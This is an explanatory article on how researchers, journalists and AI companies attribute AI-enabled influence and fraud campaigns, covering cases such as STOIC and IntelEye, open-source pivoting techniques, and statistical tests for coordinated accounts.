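# How Independent Researchers, Journalists and AI Companies Attribute AI-Enabled Abuse Campaigns

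## What attribution means and who does it

Attribution means establishing who is responsible for a campaign whose makers hide their identity. The campaign may be political propaganda, a fraud or a service that sells abuse, and its makers may use generative AI for some or most of the work. Governments, journalists, volunteer investigators, university labs and social media companies all attribute such campaigns, and since 2024 the companies that build AI models have done so too. Pamment and Smith (2022), in *Attributing Information Influence Operations*, reserve the word for a methodical process in which someone collects evidence, assesses it and clears it for publication. The result is a judgement that can be wrong and should come with a stated level of confidence.

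A small case from June 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties of attribution. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had banned a group of accounts whose users repeatedly asked for short comments and comic strips about electricity prices. The users posed as Americans from various walks of life and blamed data centres for rising household bills. Probably fake accounts on X then posted the material next to links to real news stories. This was an influence operation, a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI reported no sign of meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity.

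Users of X saw posts with a name, a picture and a complaint about the power bill. Attributing the posts meant identifying who was really behind them. OpenAI concluded that the ChatGPT accounts involved likely originated in China, and that their users were likely part of a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial-level government clients. It did not name the company or the clients.

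### Four claims inside "China did it"

The headline "China did it" would be a bad summary of that finding because it combines four claims: that these accounts belong together, that someone runs them from a particular place, that a particular operator runs them, and that a particular sponsor ordered the campaign. Each claim needs its own evidence and confidence level.

Investigators usually start by showing that accounts belong together. They call a set of accounts, sites or other assets that they judge to be under common control a cluster. The link was direct for the electricity posts, because text from the banned ChatGPT accounts appeared on X. OpenAI had weaker evidence for another batch of X accounts, which claimed that ChatGPT had leaked their users' data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. But they repeatedly reposted accounts from a cluster OpenAI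 already knew, which attacked American tariffs and technology policy, and accounts from both sets once quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. Every account that quoted the post dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI judged the connection "likely" on this evidence. It did not think a few shared images of the Philippine president were enough to tie the cluster conclusively to an older operation.

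As for location, the users in the electricity case wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, services that disguise where a connection comes from. OpenAI does not allow access from China, so this suggests the users were there, although many people outside China also write Simplified Chinese. Small details can strengthen the evidence. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who drafted emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy but prompted in Simplified characters, although Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones, and mostly worked mainland business hours. Even good evidence of location may not identify who is responsible. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, DiResta (2026) recalls from years of analysing such networks at the Stanford Internet Observatory that Twitter's technical signals might justify confidence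 that a network operated from China without establishing who ran it or whether the Chinese government directed it.

The operator is the person, team or company that runs a campaign day to day. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, identified the operator in one case in its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tracing a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French digital advertising agency. The sites looked like independent newsrooms and published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but a single account was using Claude to write and rewrite their stories. Someone had registered the domains from France within ten weeks and hosted all the sites behind a single deployment.

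Anthropic made a strong claim about who operated the websites but could say little about the sponsor, the party that orders or pays for a campaign. This agency's sites took different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying. They ran 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, typically friendly to its government's position, and Anthropic suspected one or more customers with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda. It could not confirm who had commissioned the work, and it found no evidence that any government directed it.

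People often confuse a campaign's operator with its sponsor. The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm" that targeted Americans around the 2016 election. The Russian government did not own it, but according to Pamment and Smith, the agency likely acted on the government's behalf or under instructions. This separation let President Putin distance himself from the agency. Writers who say "Kremlin-backed" without defining it leave readers unsure what role the government played.

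Operators can also hide their identity from their own staff. In October 2026 OpenAI exposed the Social Research Center, a supposed Latin American think tank whose local employees apparently did not know they worked for a Russian group. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that OpenAI judged the Russians to be in control, rather than employees or observers, because they had used ChatGPT to generate reports discussing wage scales, hiring and firing. A local employee asked who ran the center might have given an honest but wrong answer. OpenAI did not name a Russian agency as the sponsor.

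### What counts as AI-enabled

The label covers uses with different degrees of automation. In the simplest cases, a person asks a chatbot for a comment, a translation or an invented biography and pastes it into an account by hand. Much of the activity described in OpenAI's May 2024 report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, was of this kind, and Michigan Public (2024) reported that none of those operations relied on AI material alone. The French agency's system was more automated. It took in real news articles and produced slanted versions in a fixed format, ready to publish.

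In the more automated campaigns, software runs the accounts. Anthropic found an Istanbul technology company selling access to a platform, built with Claude, that managed about a thousand fake X accounts and mainly targeted Malaysian politics. The platform warmed up each account to make it look real and had a setting for how many artificial views each target should receive. Other operators now use agents, AI systems that carry out chains of tasks with little supervision, and keep files of doctrine and evasion rules for the agents to reuse. Fraud has also become more automated. In a romance scam that OpenAI said was "very likely" based in Cambodia, an AI chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist and handled the first contact with victims, before a mix of human workers and automation took over on Telegram.

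All of this describes how people did the work but doesn't identify them. The nine influence operations in Anthropic's 2026 report involved governments, state media, private firms, domestic political operators and an opposition movement in exile. America's adversaries are not the only ones interested in such operations. *Pentagon Document* (Biddle, 2025) reported that the United States wanted machine-learning technology for AI-generated propaganda campaigns overseas.

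Investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a hint that a state was involved. Anthropic reports from its hacking cases that this no longer works, because individuals working alone can now use AI to run campaigns that once took a skilled team. The choice of model is also a poor clue. The people behind the electricity posts used American AI for posts that attacked American AI, and OpenAI could not say why.

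### Who can see what

Open-source investigation, or OSINT, uses material that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posts, domain records and company registers. Journalists, nonprofit groups and academics mostly work this way. Platforms and AI companies have the records of their own services, and AI companies employ threat-intelligence teams that investigate misuse of the company's product and ban those responsible. The table below combines Pamment and Smith's division of the evidence with DiResta's description of platforms and Anthropic's description of its own position.

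| Who attributes | What they can see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source groups and journalists | Public posts on many platforms, domain ownership, company records; sometimes leaked documents | Login records, IP addresses behind accounts, closed groups |
| Academic labs | Patterns across large sets of public posts, such as timing and shared text; datasets that platforms choose to release | The technical signals behind a platform's decision; full post data where access is costly |
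| Social platforms | IP addresses, logins, devices and hidden connections among accounts | Activity on other services; how the operator planned and wrote the material |
| AI companies | Prompts, drafts and uploaded work reports, often before anything is public | What happens after the material leaves the model; work done on a rival's model or on one that operators run on their own machines |

None of the four routinely sees payments, which largely explains why claims about sponsors are so often vague. Intelligence agencies, by contrast, can intercept communications and follow financial trails, and states can obtain company data through court warrants.

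The table also makes the groups look more independent of one another than they are. Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations by 24 organisations. Only 19 of the reports made their own attribution, while 26 cited someone else's, ten added evidence to someone else's, and four made none. Typically, a platform told a few trusted research teams about a coming takedown, and those teams tried, sometimes unsuccessfully, to corroborate the platform's attribution from public material, without the technical data that had persuaded the platform. When a platform and a research group name the same culprit, they may therefore be relying on the same evidence.

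Outside researchers also give evidence to companies. After a tip from the open-source project All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic removed an account that had supplied pro-Russian material to a radio station in the Central African Republic. The project had independently confirmed the identities of people in the network. This is real corroboration because the two organizations started from different records.

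### From platform takedowns to AI-company reports

Russian interference in the 2016 US election turned the study of influence operations from a scattered interest into a field. *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022) describes professionals rushing in from academia, industry and nonprofits, bringing habits from cybersecurity and counterextremism but no shared standards. Platforms began announcing takedowns, and the three largest announced more than 350 between 2018 and mid-2022. Some announcements included data. In August 2019, for example, Twitter released 3.6 million tweets from 940 accounts that it linked to the Chinese government, and a team of three at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute analyzed them. The Stanford Internet Observatory alone published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024.

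Much of this then disappeared. Twitter gave researchers six more datasets on 26 October 2022, and Elon Musk bought the company the next day. Data from the platform, now X, became harder and more expensive to get. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Clemson University researchers who recently tracked Russian stories about Ukraine's president explain that they mostly worked from counts of posts containing certain words. The US government also dismantled much of its own monitoring capacity.

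X's first public takedown in years, in August 2026, shows how quickly people merge the four claims into one. The company said that it had investigated "suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts" and found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy. The headline of Nitzberg (2026), *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, presented a suspicion about origin as a finding about a state. Those 200 accounts also shared a theme with the electricity posts that OpenAI had described in June, but that is not evidence of common control, especially since many real Americans share the theme.

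AI companies began publishing attributions in 2024. OpenAI published its first threat report that February and its first report on covert influence operations in May. The May report included an operation by the Israeli firm STOIC, and in it OpenAI credited years of detailed reporting by platforms and the open-source community. By 2025 such reports were regular. The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has ten case studies, which cover hacking, a job scam and a fake-IT-worker scheme as well as propaganda. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November of that year. In October, OpenAI linked an operation that Anthropic had exposed to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, and it credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the connection. In 2026, OpenAI published reports in February, June, August and October, and Anthropic in September.

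### What attribution is for

How specific an attribution must be depends on its purpose. Takedowns require the least, because a platform can remove accounts once it shows that they are fake and work together, even if it doesn't know who funds them. Public warnings don't need to name the culprit either. When scammers posed as law firms and offered to recover money for people whom other scammers had already robbed, the FBI and at least one of the impersonated firms issued public alerts. Potential victims needed to recognise the scam but had little need to know who ran it.

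Sanctions and diplomatic expulsions punish a state, so they depend on the sponsor claim, which has the thinnest evidence. Smith and colleagues warn that a wrong attribution could lead policymakers to retaliate wrongly. Prosecution needs identified people and evidence that will stand up in court, so companies hand that work over to the police. For example, Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes how Meta and 14 other technology companies worked with law enforcement from ten countries against scam networks in West Africa.

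The remaining purpose is public knowledge, which is the usual reason for publishing an attribution. Even a correct attribution can mislead readers if it doesn't convey the campaign's scale. DiResta gives the example of six networks, three connected to China and three to Iran, that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterms. They produced 705,864 tweets, 84% of which got no likes.

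## How investigators trace operators from public evidence

Journalists and volunteer researchers can't look up who logged in to an account or what someone typed into a chatbot, so they usually begin with a suspicious post. From there they try to find related accounts, then a website, then a company, and with luck a paying client. Many investigations succeed at one of these steps and get stuck at the next.

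In the 2024 STOIC case, accounts posing as Americans and Canadians promoted Israel's side of the war in Gaza, often in replies to members of the US Congress. Volunteers, a think tank, two technology companies and several newspapers each worked out part of who was behind the accounts. They published at different times, so their contributions are fairly easy to tell apart.

### The first post and its copies

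In early February 2024, the disinformation researcher Marc Owen Jones exposed a network of hundreds of sockpuppets, accounts that someone runs under invented identities. Jones had noticed that they used stolen profile pictures and that most of the accounts were created on the same day. The attention Jones's posts drew on X prompted FakeReporter, an Israeli group of open-source investigators, to investigate the network. FakeReporter describes this in the first edition of *Pro-Israeli Influence Network*, published in March 2024.

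A suspicious post proves almost nothing, because many real people use somebody else's photo or hold the opinions a propagandist would want them to. But it gives an investigator something to search for, such as a phrase, a picture or a link.

Before searching, careful investigators save what they have, because operators can delete it. They note the address and time of each post and put a copy in a public archive, where other people can check it. An archived page is good evidence of what a site displayed on a certain date, though not of who wrote it. Screenshots are weaker evidence because anyone can edit them. Archiving can fail when an operator sets up a site to show unwanted visitors a harmless page.

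The date when accounts stop posting can also help investigators trace an operator. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is part of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) describes accounts for two of STOIC's websites that last posted on 28 May 2024, the day before Meta publicly named the company. This looks like an operator shutting down in a hurry, but the timing would be weak evidence if nothing else connected the accounts.

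Investigators next look for copies by searching for the exact wording of a post and running its pictures through reverse image search, which finds other places where the same image appears. Between November 2023 and February 2024, FakeReporter used this method to find hundreds of fake profiles on X and Facebook with matching names, profile pictures and cover photos. Many posted identical slogans about the safety of Jewish students at American universities. They also repeatedly linked to three supposed publications, called Non-Agenda, The Moral Alliance and Unfold Magazine. Unfold's X account was created on the same date as most of the fake profiles.

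Identical text alone is poor evidence of common control, because advocacy groups openly give supporters wording to paste and real people often copy jokes and complaints from one another. An innocent explanation is much harder to find when accounts were also created on the same date, use stolen profile photos and link to the same obscure website. Academic labs have statistical tests for separating coordination from coincidence, but newsrooms mostly collect traits like these until an innocent explanation becomes implausible.

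Investigators may find a convincing cluster of accounts and still be unable to identify the operator. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) describes more than fifty accounts with the same politics and many of the same habits as the STOIC network. At least 35 had profile pictures that may have come from a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image generator that tends to put the eyes in the same position. Four of the pictures still had the same generator's watermark in the corner. Two accounts were created a day apart in June 2016 and first posted on 21 January 2024, four minutes apart.

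All this made coordination likely, but several parties could have been behind it. One account had earlier posted about a political movement in Bangladesh, so someone may have hijacked or bought it. Old accounts that a dealer sells in batches will have similar opening dates whoever buys them. The network also shared graphics from a group that recruited pro-Israel volunteers through an online form. DFRLab rightly said it did not know whether the accounts were linked to STOIC or simply had similar tactics and aims.

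Generative AI makes the search for copies harder, since a language model can reword one talking point in many ways, but many operators don't bother. Graphika, a company that maps online networks, examined nine influence operations in *Cheap Tricks* (2025) and found that they used AI widely but mostly produced poor material that drew little engagement. Poor output can reveal that an account is fake. One profile picture in the network DFRLab examined showed a bearded man in a T-shirt that read "TRUIP".

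### Pivoting from site to site

A pivot is a step from one known asset to another through a trait they share. Websites offer more pivots than social media accounts because somebody has to register, host and build each site. The June edition of FakeReporter's *Pro-Israeli Influence Network* (2024) describes a chain of pivots in enough detail for a reader to follow each search.

On 22 and 23 April 2024, two of the network's publications and several fake profiles posted the same sentence about uncertainty at universities. Each post linked to The Good Samaritan, a site with a map marking American universities as safe or unsafe for Jewish students. FakeReporter's researchers opened the page's HTML, the code a browser uses to build it, and found a description inviting visitors to explore faith and heritage "at Moral Alliances". The Moral Alliance was the only one of the network's three publications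 for which the researchers had never found a website.

They pasted the description into Yandex, a Russian search engine, and got one result, a domain with Moral Alliance's name that redirected to The Good Samaritan. They searched Bing for a sentence from the site's homepage and found a second domain with the same name. They then found the IP address of the second domain's server and did a reverse lookup, which lists the other domains at an address.

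One of the four sites was supposedly anarchist and opposed a Palestinian state on the grounds that anarchists should oppose all states. Another was about the Arab slave trade and seemed to take much of its text from Wikipedia. The third, The Human Fellowship, had no obvious audience. The fourth, United Citizens for Canada, portrayed Muslim Canadians as a threat to Western values.

When DFRLab wrote about the Canadian site in March, it suspected a link to the network that FakeReporter had exposed but could not prove one. The reverse lookup connected the two.

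FakeReporter overstated its case when it concluded from the shared address that the sites "unmistakably" belonged to one operator. Hosting companies often put unrelated customers behind one address, and cloud companies reassign addresses when a customer leaves. The link is more plausible because the lookup found a handful of political sites, not thousands of shops and blogs. Better evidence comes from the Human Fellowship's pages, which mentioned "The Moral Alliance" in a few places, apparently because someone had reused the wording and forgotten to change the name. An unrelated customer on the same server would have no reason to reuse that text.

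The lookup also missed The Human Fellowship's social media presence. FakeReporter thought there was none, but DFRLab later found accounts on X promoting it.

Other investigations use other shared traits. Alethea, a company that tracks online manipulation, noticed that someone had registered three cloned news domains on the same day, and that 16 throwaway link domains all led through one redirect server. Those findings appear in Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), on the Russian campaign known as Doppelgänger. The most common pivots, and the usual ways they go wrong, are these:

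| Shared trait | What it supports | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Domain owner or registration date | One buyer set up the sites together | Privacy services hide owners' names; large registrars sell thousands of domains a day |
| Server address | The sites share a hosting account | Unrelated customers share servers; protective services hide the real address |
| Tracking code, the number an analytics or advertising service gives a customer | One customer account receives data from all the sites | A developer copies another site's template, code included; a web agency uses one account for many clients |
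| Source code or a repository account | The same developer worked on the sites | Developers reuse code and take freelance work; anyone can open an account in another person's name |
| Location label on a social media account | Someone used the account from that country or region | VPNs and proxies change the apparent location |
| Company register or job advert | A real business exists, with named directors or a need for certain skills | Owners appoint stand-in directors; honest marketing firms hire for the same jobs |

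A long chain of pivots is weaker than it looks. If an investigator takes four steps, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole chain has only about a 66% chance of being right. Several traits that each connect the same two sites are stronger evidence than several steps in a row, because the investigator still has a case if one of them turns out to be wrong.

### How the sites led to a company

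Meta named STOIC as the network's operator before FakeReporter did, in its quarterly threat report of 29 May 2024, and said it had sent the firm a cease-and-desist letter. Meta removed more than 500 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, eleven pages and one group. OpenAI, which like Meta could draw on private records, named the firm at about the same time and found that the network had used OpenAI's models to create content.

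FakeReporter then looked for a connection that outsiders could inspect. The operators of the newly discovered websites had accidentally exposed their source code through Git, a system programmers use to track changes. The code referred to an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The account's username resembled the name of a STOIC co-founder listed on the company's website.

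The labels in that GitHub account included "stoico_back" and "farm_back". Michigan Public reported that "stoico" was the company's internet domain name. The code under "farm_back" was a basic tool for creating and managing social media users. The lines disappeared after FakeReporter documented them, and the profile went offline, although it still came up in search results.

This evidence is stronger than a username alone, which anyone could have registered. The websites' own code led to the account, and the account held both the company's name and software for running fake users. To fake that link, someone would have had to plant the reference in the sites' code and hope an investigator found it. A more realistic alternative is that one developer did the work as a freelance job, which the code can't rule out.

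FakeReporter also knew which company it was looking for by then. An investigator who already has a name sees resemblances to it more easily, so the discovery would be stronger evidence if it had come before Meta's report. But Meta had identified the same company from different records. The claim that STOIC operated the network is strong because both private and public evidence support it.

The public evidence of AI use was much weaker. FakeReporter pointed to what it called an AI-altered video on the Canadian site's YouTube channel, but the video does not show how the operators wrote thousands of posts and comments. Establishing that required OpenAI's records.

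Other investigations have started from a company that was already under suspicion. In May 2026 Reuters reported on BlackCore, an Israeli influence-for-hire company, and its alleged campaigns around the French municipal elections. Viginum, the French agency that watches for foreign interference, published two reports in June. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, then examined BlackCore's digital infrastructure and found that the company had also worked in Angola. Its *Research Note* (2026) describes a training programme for government employees there that included launching a supervised influence operation. The usual division between operator and sponsor doesn't quite fit this arrangement, because if government employees run the accounts while a contractor supervises, both do part of the operator's job.

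### Who paid

Newspapers reported who had hired STOIC, which source code could not have shown. Haaretz reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign and used a private organisation to run it because it feared exposure. The New York Times reported that STOIC took its orders from the ministry, according to The New Arab's *Israel reportedly organised online disinformation campaign to gain US support* (2024). The Times put the ministry's budget for the campaign at about $2 million. The Verge noted that the Times got its details from internal documents and people involved in the campaign.

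The ministry denied involvement. The minister, Amichai Chikli, also denied it on X and said that FakeReporter was slandering Israel and its soldiers, Michigan Public reported. STOIC did not respond to interview requests from NPR, the American public radio network.

Documents and insiders are the right kind of evidence for a claim about a sponsor. Without them, the claim would have been little more than a guess based on whose interests the posts served. But readers could not examine this evidence as they could the websites' code. Insiders may have grudges, and a contractor's employee may know only what the boss said about the client. The sponsor claim in this case is well supported, but it is weaker than the operator claim. Some coverage did not distinguish between the two. CyberScoop, for example, called the operation "government-led" in its opening sentence.

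Sometimes a public filing names both the contractor and the government it works for. The United States requires people who do political or publicity work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department. The Forward's *Israel's secret 'Esther Project'* reports that, according to such filings, a firm called Bridges Partners was to manage a network of influencers for the Israeli government. These filings are close to an admission because the contractor makes them under threat of legal penalties, but they only cover contractors who decide to file. Ordinary company registers are less informative about sponsors because they list directors and owners, not customers.

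Investigators can sometimes trace operators through leaked documents. In 2025 Haaretz used documents from 2022 to link an online campaign supporting Serbia's president, Aleksandar Vučić, to two firms. Perception, which belonged to advisers of Israel's prime minister, devised the strategy, and Koios carried it out through fake accounts and websites. BGNES's *Netanyahu's associates polish the image of Aleksandar Vucic's regime for a fee* (2025) summarises the findings. The documents had been online for more than two years and disappeared only in the weeks before Haaretz published its article. One still had its editing history, and an early version contained details of the Serbian campaign.

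A plan from 2022 doesn't prove that anyone carried it out, but Haaretz's reporters strengthened their case by finding about 20 fake personas, along with news sites and blogs, that behaved as the plan would suggest. Many of the accounts were opened on the same date, and the same group of fake profiles followed most of them. Koios describes itself as a fraud-prevention firm. Haaretz had earlier reported that Perception and another Israeli firm ran a campaign to improve Qatar's image, and The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu aides led PR campaign to boost Qatar’s image* records a denial from one of the advisers.

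The documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, are harder to interpret. Two researchers at Vanderbilt University, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, publicized them in August 2025. The documents described an AI system for producing propaganda tailored to its audience, and the company had apparently collected data on 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. GoLaxy denied to The New York Times that it was building a bot network or profiling people psychologically. It said its products mainly used open-source data and that it did not specially collect data on American officials. Such documents are good evidence of what a company was building or hoped to sell, but much weaker evidence that it ran a particular campaign. Companies that sell influence also have good reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

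### The accounts that backed Nvidia

In November 2026 the Midas Project, a group that scrutinises the AI industry, published an investigation that shows how much a researcher can learn from public posts. The Financial Times had just run a damaging story about Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and dozens of accounts quickly defended him. Six of them argued, in nearly the same words, that the story raised no export concerns because Huang had said in May that China would not get Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips.

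*Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (2026), from the Midas Project's publication Model Republic, connects these accounts to a network of more than 400 on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The network had posted thousands of times since November 2025, mainly against limits on selling advanced chips to China. Dozens of its accounts had replied more than 100 times to a former White House official who supports the limits. One account posted the same reply to a congresswoman three times in eight minutes. The article links to archived copies of many of the replies, so readers can check them even if the accounts disappear.

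The accounts' users claimed to be day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist, among others. The researchers used a fairly new kind of evidence, the label on X showing an account's country or region. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American, but for nearly all of those it added a warning that the location might not be accurate. This suggests that the users connected through a VPN or proxy.

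Such labels have exposed other accounts posing as Americans. The Insider reported on five groups of pro-Trump accounts that analysts at a project called Bot Blocker traced to Southeast Asia, the largest with more than 200 accounts. It also cautioned that the labels don't always show the precise location. A warning on one account is very weak evidence, because many Americans use VPNs for ordinary reasons, but the same warning on hundreds of accounts that also share talking points is hard to explain by chance.

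The evidence that the accounts belong together is therefore good. Model Republic also traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. The repeated phrases and location warnings could not support that attribution, because a VPN can hide a user in Israel as well as one in Vietnam. The attribution requires other evidence, such as accounts, documents or infrastructure already known to belong to the operation.

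The sponsor is even less certain. Nvidia benefits from posts in favour of selling its chips, but that doesn't show that it paid for them. A company spokesperson told the Midas Project that Nvidia had recently become aware of the accounts and had tried to identify their source, so far without success. The same network also supported the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, which suggests, as Model Republic concludes, a business that works for several clients. The buyer of the chip posts could be anyone who wanted the sales allowed.

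The repeated wording isn't evidence of AI use either, since people were pasting talking points into fake accounts long before ChatGPT. If anything, six nearly identical posts suggest that the operator made little use of a language model, which could easily have written six different ones.

A few days later, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) reported on real people who were promoting similar views. More than 80 influencers on X had likely been paid to share articles friendly to the AI industry, some of them defending chip sales to China. Most posts gave no sign of sponsorship, but one disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a political group. A disclosure like this can tell an investigator more about a campaign's sponsor than thousands of unlabelled posts, but it isn't evidence about the 400 fake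 accounts, because separate campaigns can promote the same views for different customers.

### Agents that leave no company logs

Users can download an open-weight AI model and run it themselves, which leaves its developer with no record of what they do with it. Investigators may therefore have no equivalent of the OpenAI records that settled whether AI was used in the STOIC case. In September 2026 The New York Times published an investigation into campaigns that used such models, which The Jerusalem Post (2026) summarised.

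The operators used Chinese open-weight models to build AI agents that opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false information about politics and current events. American officials told the Times that this was one of the first times agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. Officials and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms.

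Much of that tracing depended on American intelligence agencies. A newspaper can question the officials and compare their claims with outside experts' opinions, but its readers can't check the evidence as they could with FakeReporter's searches. Officials also choose what to disclose, and they may benefit from drawing attention to Chinese models.

The Times reported that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware maker NSO Group, ran about 1,000 AI-powered fake accounts that posted about the coming Israeli election. One of the company's co-founders confirmed much of this, which is better evidence than an official's word. The co-founder said IntelEye had bought 10,000 social media accounts and handed them to agents built on DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement and weren't very successful.

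This is why a request for comment is part of the investigation as well as a courtesy. The posts alone could not have shown which model wrote them or how many accounts the company had bought. The answer established who ran the accounts and that AI was involved. Reporters learn the most when they ask about specific facts, because a company disputing the interpretation will often confirm the facts in its reply. Flat denials are less useful because guilty and innocent companies both issue them, and silence is no more useful.

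The co-founder disputed the interpretation, telling the Times that "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns" and describing the work as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. The agents had posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which is consistent with an experiment, an attempt to stir up an argument, or a demonstration for future customers. A research plan from before the accounts went live would support the company's explanation, while a client's invoice would contradict it. Without either, it is reasonable to say that IntelEye ran deceptive accounts during an election season and to leave its purpose open.

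Agents may also make the earlier steps harder. Kyle Crichton, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told the Times that agents can look more like human users. An agent that gives each account its own habits would remove many of the shared traits that investigators use to build a cluster. The operator would still need servers, accounts and software, and could still be careless with them.

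The security company Rapid7 found that the people behind a cryptocurrency fraud had left a directory on their server open to the web. The directory contained prompts they had written to AI coding assistants and a history of the commands they had typed. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) uses these files to show that they had relied on AI throughout the development of their tools, including to disguise code and fix faults. In this case, the server was nearly as informative as an AI company's logs would have been. But prompts on an abandoned server don't come with a customer's name or payment details, so they are better evidence of how someone built the fraud than of who did it.

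## How academic labs test for coordination and origin

When six accounts post nearly the same sentence, reporters have to guess how often strangers would do that by chance, while academic labs try to calculate it. The labs collect posts from thousands of accounts, measure how similar each pair of accounts is, and compare the result with what they would expect from people acting independently. This can produce good evidence that accounts are linked, but much weaker evidence of who runs them.

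### Measuring how alike two accounts are

Most labs use some version of the method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020). Researchers list what each account shared, such as links, hashtags or reposted messages. They can also record timing by dividing the calendar into short slots and listing those in which each account posted.

Thousands of unconnected people share a popular item, so rare items get more weight. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, define the weight of item *j* as

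$$\mathrm{idf}_j=\ln\left(1+\frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

where *N* is the number of accounts and *n<sub>j</sub>* is the number that shared the item. If account *a* shared the item *c<sub>aj</sub>* times, its score for that item is

$$x_{aj}=c_{aj}\,\mathrm{idf}_j$$

Each account now has a list of scores, and the similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$s_{ab}=\frac{\sum_j x_{aj}x_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{aj}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j x_{bj}^2}}$$

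The result is 0 if the accounts have nothing in common and 1 if they shared the same things in the same proportions.

Suppose a dataset has only four accounts, which shared four links this many times:

| | News story | Campus map | Recipe | Football page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account A | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Account B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Account C | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Account D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight of the link | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

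A scores 3 × 0.69 = 2.08 for the news story and 2 × 1.10 = 2.20 for the map. B scores 0.69 and 2.20. Their similarity is

$$\frac{2.08\times0.69+2.20\times2.20}{3.03\times2.30}\approx0.90$$

A and C have only the news story in common, and their similarity is 0.54. The other four pairs score 0.43 or less. If the researchers keep only links above 0.6, A and B form a cluster and the other two accounts drop out. Without the weights, A would score 0.79 with C and 0.69 with D, and the same cutoff would put all four accounts in one cluster because they have the news story in common.

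The similarity cutoff matters a lot, and researchers have often chosen it by rule of thumb. Pacheco and colleagues kept the most similar 0.5% of links, a rule that will always flag some accounts, even if every account in the dataset is honest. *Socio-Linguistic Characteristics of Coordinated Inauthentic Accounts* (2023) required a similarity above 0.99 for posting times and called the figure arbitrary, though the results held up under other cutoffs.

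### Comparing accounts with chance

Two people who each share hundreds of popular posts will overlap heavily without ever having heard of each other. To allow for this, Silva and colleagues built a model of independent behaviour, known as a null model. They kept each account's level of activity and each item's popularity but shuffled who shared what, so that any remaining similarity came from chance. They drew 100,000 shuffled comparisons for each combination of activity levels. If *β* of *B* draws are at least as similar as the real pair, the pair's p-value is

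$$p=\frac{1+\beta}{1+B}$$

In data on a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74, so a fixed cutoff would have treated them alike. But a score that high would arise by chance less than 1% of the time for the less active pair and more than 90% of the time for the more active one.

Silva and colleagues then combined the p-values for reposts, hashtags and links, and ranked accounts by how suspicious they looked. They tested this on nine operations that a platform had already identified, using about 152,000 accounts, including ordinary ones for comparison. The best version had an average AUC of 0.75, meaning that a randomly chosen operation account ranked above a randomly chosen ordinary account about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Results varied widely between operations. The ranking was almost perfect for a Venezuelan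 operation but had an AUC of 0.34 for an Iranian one, where ordinary accounts tended to look more coordinated than the fake ones.

The labels also came from the platform's own takedowns, so the test measures how well outsiders can reproduce the platform's judgement. It can't measure how well they would find operations the platform missed.

### When most accounts are real

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms if fake accounts are rare. Suppose one account in 1,000 is fake, and a classifier catches 95% of fakes while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine accounts. Out of 100,000 accounts, 100 are fake and the classifier flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine ones. The chance that a flagged account is fake is

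$$\frac{95}{95+999}\approx 8.7\%$$

Catching every fake would raise the figure only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%. Searching where fakes are common helps even more. If one account in ten is fake, about 91% of the accounts the original classifier flags will be fake. This is why labs usually start from a tip or an odd hashtag rather than a whole platform.

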